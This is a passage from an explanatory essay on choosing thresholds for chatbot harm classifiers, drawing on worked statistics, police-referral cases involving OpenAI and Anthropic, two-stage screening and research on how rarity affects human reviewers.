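The rule works only if p is a real frequency, meaning that about 9.1% of the messages the classifier scores at 9.1% are harmful in the company's own traffic. Suppose a developer trained the classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, and its probabilities are correct for that mixture. A score of 9.1% then means odds of 1 to 10 on the training data. In traffic with 999 harmless messages for every harmful one, the same score means odds of 1 to 9,990, or a probability of 0.01%. To flag only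 messages with a true probability of at least 9.1%, the company would have to set its threshold at 99%.

A company can check its probabilities by labelling messages that score close to the cut-off. If the probabilities are accurate, about 45 out of 500 messages should be harmful at a cut-off of 9.1%. At a cut-off of 0.1%, a sample of 500 would have only about a 40% chance of containing any harmful messages, and a useful check would take many thousands of labels. The more serious a miss is, the lower the cut-off should be, and the harder it is to verify that it is in the right place.

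The rule also requires measuring the harms of both errors on one scale, but no such scale exists for a death and an invasion of privacy. The harms fall on different people, since a false flag burdens the harmless user and the reviewer, while a missed threat may lead to a stranger's death. People can still reason with a rough ratio of one harm to the other, and an explicit ratio is easier to criticise than a recall target chosen by feel.

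Two further assumptions often fail in practice. One is that every false flag is equally bad. Once reviewers have no time left, each additional flag pushes another out of the queue, so the review budget determines the threshold. The other is that catching a message prevents the harm. If reviewers can help in only one case in ten, a miss that would have been as bad as 1,000 false flags is effectively as bad as 100, and the cut-off rises from 0.1% to 1%.

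### One classifier, several thresholds

Showing a banner by mistake does far less damage than sending police by mistake, so one classifier may need a different threshold for each response. The example below uses invented figures for the damage each error does, with a miss set at 1,000.

| Response to a flag | Cost when the flag is wrong | Act when the probability of harm is at least |
|---|---|---|
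| Show a crisis-line banner | 1 | 0.1% |
| Have a reviewer read it | 10 | 1% |
| Close the account | 250 | 20% |
| Notify the police | 3,000 | 75% |

Reasonable people would choose other costs, but most would probably still put the banner and the police far apart.

According to Anthropic's published self-harm protocol, the systems behind Claude's helpline banner look for suicidal thoughts, the fiction mentioned earlier, and people asking how to help somebody else. Anthropic can use such a wide definition because a wrong banner does little harm. It has a separate procedure for concerns that arrive another way, such as reports from users or third parties, that considers how specific and how imminent the risk is. The protocol doesn't include the classifier's threshold, recall or precision.

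A false alarm can do even less harm when the response is a more careful answer from the chatbot. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of danger, so that ChatGPT can take them into account in later conversations. In tests that imitated high-risk situations across several conversations, the notes improved the rate of safe responses by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. In ordinary conversations, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with the notes and without them. OpenAI ran these tests internally, but few companies report any measurement of the effects of false alarms.

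The harm from a miss can also vary. OpenAI is working to apply stricter limits on information that could be misused when it predicts that a user is under 18, even if the user's chats show no sign of violent intent, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). For some questions about past mass attacks, it is limiting the detail for everyone, whatever their age or reason for asking. That amounts to a threshold of zero, which needs no classifier to judge the person but also restricts every historian and journalist who asks.

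CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI doesn't automatically refer suicidal users to the police, to respect their privacy, but that human moderators review threats to others and may contact the authorities.

Reports of child sexual abuse material follow yet another standard. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for such material from January to June 2026, or about 63,000 a quarter, roughly 300 times the number of police referrals over violence in the following quarter. US law requires companies to report apparent abuse material they find, and the image itself is illegal, so reporting it doesn't require predicting what the user will do.

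### Two hundred referrals

The figure of over 200 police referrals in a quarter, or a little over two a day, comes from OpenAI's October 30, 2026 post, *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. Bot Mutiny notes that the company didn't break the number down by place or outcome or give one for an earlier quarter. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to give any number in August. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo points out that it hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of banned accounts.

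The total is tiny compared with the more than 900 million people who use ChatGPT each week. Suppose that one user in a million, or 900 people, were planning serious violence, and that OpenAI identified half of them. For three quarters of its referrals to be right, it could wrongly refer at most 150 of the other users, or one in six million. At the strictest threshold in the tables, the example classifier wrongly flags one message in 5,000. A classifier alone can't be nearly accurate enough for referrals, so the company relies on people to investigate each case.

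One referral led to the arrest of a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026) reports that he had messaged ChatGPT for almost two months about killing his eight-year-old son, attacking other people and then taking his own life. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. The justice ministry's cybercrime unit passed on the case, and three days later, on June 19, 2026, police arrested him because they believed he meant to kill the boy before the 20th. They found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope, and the head of the cybercrime police said the search had corroborated everything OpenAI supplied.

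The man spent 54 days in custody. In September he was still under investigation without charge, wore an electronic monitor and was barred from contacting his son. He denies intending harm. His lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot, and argues that OpenAI handed over only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. Under Brazilian criminal law, planning a crime is normally not punishable by itself, and investigators were still looking for evidence that he had taken a concrete step.

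Nobody can yet say whether this case was a true or a false positive. The police may have saved a child or jailed a man for fantasies, and the visible result would be the same. Every successful referral has this problem, because if the police prevent an attack, there is no attack to confirm that the referral was right. A company therefore can't measure the precision of its referrals as it measures the precision of its flags.

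Other evidence makes some cases clearer. Waldvogel and De Vynck describe a Florida man who had told ChatGPT since March that he planned to rape and murder his former girlfriend. After OpenAI contacted the FBI, local police found that he had also been sending her anonymous, menacing texts. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years of probation. OpenAI pointed to both cases as examples of its referrals, and a company naturally picks its better ones, so they are weak evidence about the other 200 or so.

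### Wrongful contact and missed warnings

People object to referrals partly because they confide in chatbots. Al-Sibai reported for the news site Futurism that people reacted furiously when OpenAI first disclosed in 2025 that it might pass conversations to the police. In October 2026, police in Florida arrested a woman who had allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Anthropic's software had flagged the chats, and an employee had judged the threat credible. The sheriff said she had admitted using Claude like a diary (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). She faces a felony charge.

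A mistaken referral can bring armed officers to the home of somebody who was writing fiction, venting or unwell. It may also do harm that a count of false positives doesn't include. If people in crisis expect a police visit, some will probably stop describing their thoughts to the chatbot. The chatbot then can't direct them to help, and the classifier has less to detect.

The opposite objection is based on a case from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account of a user there who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. An automated system had flagged the posts, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Management decided against it. In February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed eight people. According to The Atlanta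 Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026), OpenAI said it had found no credible or imminent planning, which its standard for referrals required. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later apologised.

In this case the classifier flagged the messages, but they didn't meet OpenAI's last and strictest threshold, the one for referral to the police. A better classifier would have made no difference. OpenAI then changed that threshold, and said within weeks that its new policy would have sent the messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). The current criteria, as OpenAI described them in April, allow a referral even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a method and a time.

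One terrible miss can't settle where the threshold should be, because that also depends on how many other users wrote similar things and hurt nobody. Almost everyone would think it right to call the police on all of them if there were three harmless users, but fewer would if there were 3,000. OpenAI knows how many accounts it banned for violent content without making a referral. Publishing that number beside the number of referrals would help outsiders judge the threshold far more than another case history would.

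Milder alerts, such as those sent to parents, can fail too. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, found that testers received no parental alert when they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents. That is too few accounts to estimate recall precisely, and new accounts have no history for a system to draw on. Still, a system that caught a quarter of such accounts would miss twelve in a row only about 3% of the time. Wrongly alerting a parent does much less harm than wrongly alerting the police, though it can be serious for a child whose parent is the problem.

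### Adding a second screen

A company can avoid choosing between many false flags and many misses by screening twice. In the running example, the first screen flags 10,790 messages, of which 800 are harmful. Suppose a second classifier with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate screens only the flagged messages.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
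| After the first screen | 800 | 9,990 | 10,790 | 7.4% |
| After the second screen | 720 | 200 | 920 | 78% |

Reviewers now receive 920 messages, and nearly four in five are harmful. After the first screen, the odds that a flagged message is harmful are 1 to 12.5. The second screen has a likelihood ratio of 45 (90% / 2%), which raises those odds to 3.6 to 1.

The second screen discards 80 harmful messages, which lowers recall from 80% to 72%. The company could also reach 72% recall by tightening the first classifier's threshold and using no second screen, but reviewers would then receive about 7,100 messages, only 10% of them harmful.

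The second screen handles about 1% of the traffic, so it can be slow and expensive per message. If a large language model that reads the whole conversation costs one cent per message, screening the flagged messages costs $108, compared with $10,000 for the full million. The company could still show a banner to the users whose 9,870 messages the second screen rejects, and have reviewers sample those messages to estimate how many are harmful.

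### When both screens make the same mistakes

The 78% depends on the second screen wrongly passing on 2% of the harmless messages that the first screen flagged. Those messages resemble harmful ones more than most harmless messages do, so a developer who measured the 2% on ordinary traffic should expect a worse result.

In the earlier case, 4% of harmless messages are crude, and the first screen flags 13% of those and 0.5% of the rest. Crude messages then account for about 5,195 of its 9,990 false flags, or 52%. Suppose the second screen has the same weakness, and wrongly flags 26% of crude messages and 1% of the others. Its false positive rate on all harmless traffic is still 2%, as advertised. But it wrongly flags 26% of the 5,195 crude messages and 1% of the other 4,795, which makes about 1,400 messages, or 14% of the first screen's false flags. Of the roughly 2,120 messages that both screens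 flag, 720 are harmful, so precision is 34%, less than half of what the company expected.

If the second screen flagged 90% of the harmless messages it received, the same share as of the harmful ones, precision would remain at 7.4%, because the effect would be the same as discarding a tenth of the messages at random.

Shared mistakes on harmful messages, by contrast, limit the loss of recall. A second screen with 90% recall on all 1,000 harmful messages misses 100 of them. If the first screen had already missed all 100, recall stays at 80%. If the first had caught all 100, recall falls to 70%. Adding a second classifier similar to the first therefore loses few additional harmful messages but also removes few false flags.

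A useful second screen needs information the first one lacks, such as the rest of the conversation or the account's history. The company should test it on text the first screen flagged, which reviewers have already labelled.

### People miss more when harm is rare

Human reviewers are also a screen, and their recall and false positive rate depend on how often they find something. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) objected in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that many such misses were motor errors by people used to answering "no", and found that the misses largely disappeared when people could correct their previous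 answer.

Hasty key presses can't easily explain why radiologists missed more cancers when cancer was rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

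An experiment with text produced a similar result. In *Hacking the Human* (2018), Sawyer and Hancock gave people 300 emails to process, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were most likely to succeed at 1%, though each person saw only three attacks at that rate. Comparable experiments with working content moderators are hard to find, so applying any of these numbers to moderators is a guess.

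Even if this is only a guess, it affects the choice of threshold. Suppose reviewers miss 12% of the harmful messages they read at the 80% recall threshold, where precision is 7.4%, and 30% at the 95% threshold, where it is 0.9%. They would recognise 704 of the 800 harmful messages flagged at the 80% threshold and 665 of the 950 flagged at the 95% threshold. The 95% threshold would therefore require more than nine times as much reading and find fewer cases. The 12% is optimistic, since the radiologists achieved it when half of the images showed cancer, but the two thresholds would find equally many cases only if reviewers missed 17% at the 80% threshold. A second screen that raises precision to 78% may therefore improve the reviewers' recall as well as save them time.

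Reviewers may also be swayed by the flag. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers gave the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. A moderator who sees "self-harm, 0.86" above a message may be swayed just as easily. Hiding the score until the reviewer has decided would prevent some of this, although the reviewer would still know the message was flagged.

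Rarity can also lead people to raise more false alarms. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, showed people a long series of dots and asked which were blue. As blue dots became rare, people began to call purple ones blue. Similarly, when people judged whether research proposals were ethical, they rejected more innocent ones as bad ones became rare. Reviewing messages involves both searching and judging, so a moderator can overlook one alarming line in a long conversation, as the luggage searchers overlooked a tool, and can also start to see ordinary rudeness as threatening after a quiet week.

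Airport security handles the first problem by projecting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans, and a review team could do the same with old messages known to be harmful. Adding 1,000 of them to the 10,790 flagged messages would raise the harmful share from 7.4% to 15% and add about 9% to the reading. The company could also estimate the reviewers' recall directly from the share of planted messages they catch. But the reviewers would have to read more than twice as many disturbing messages.
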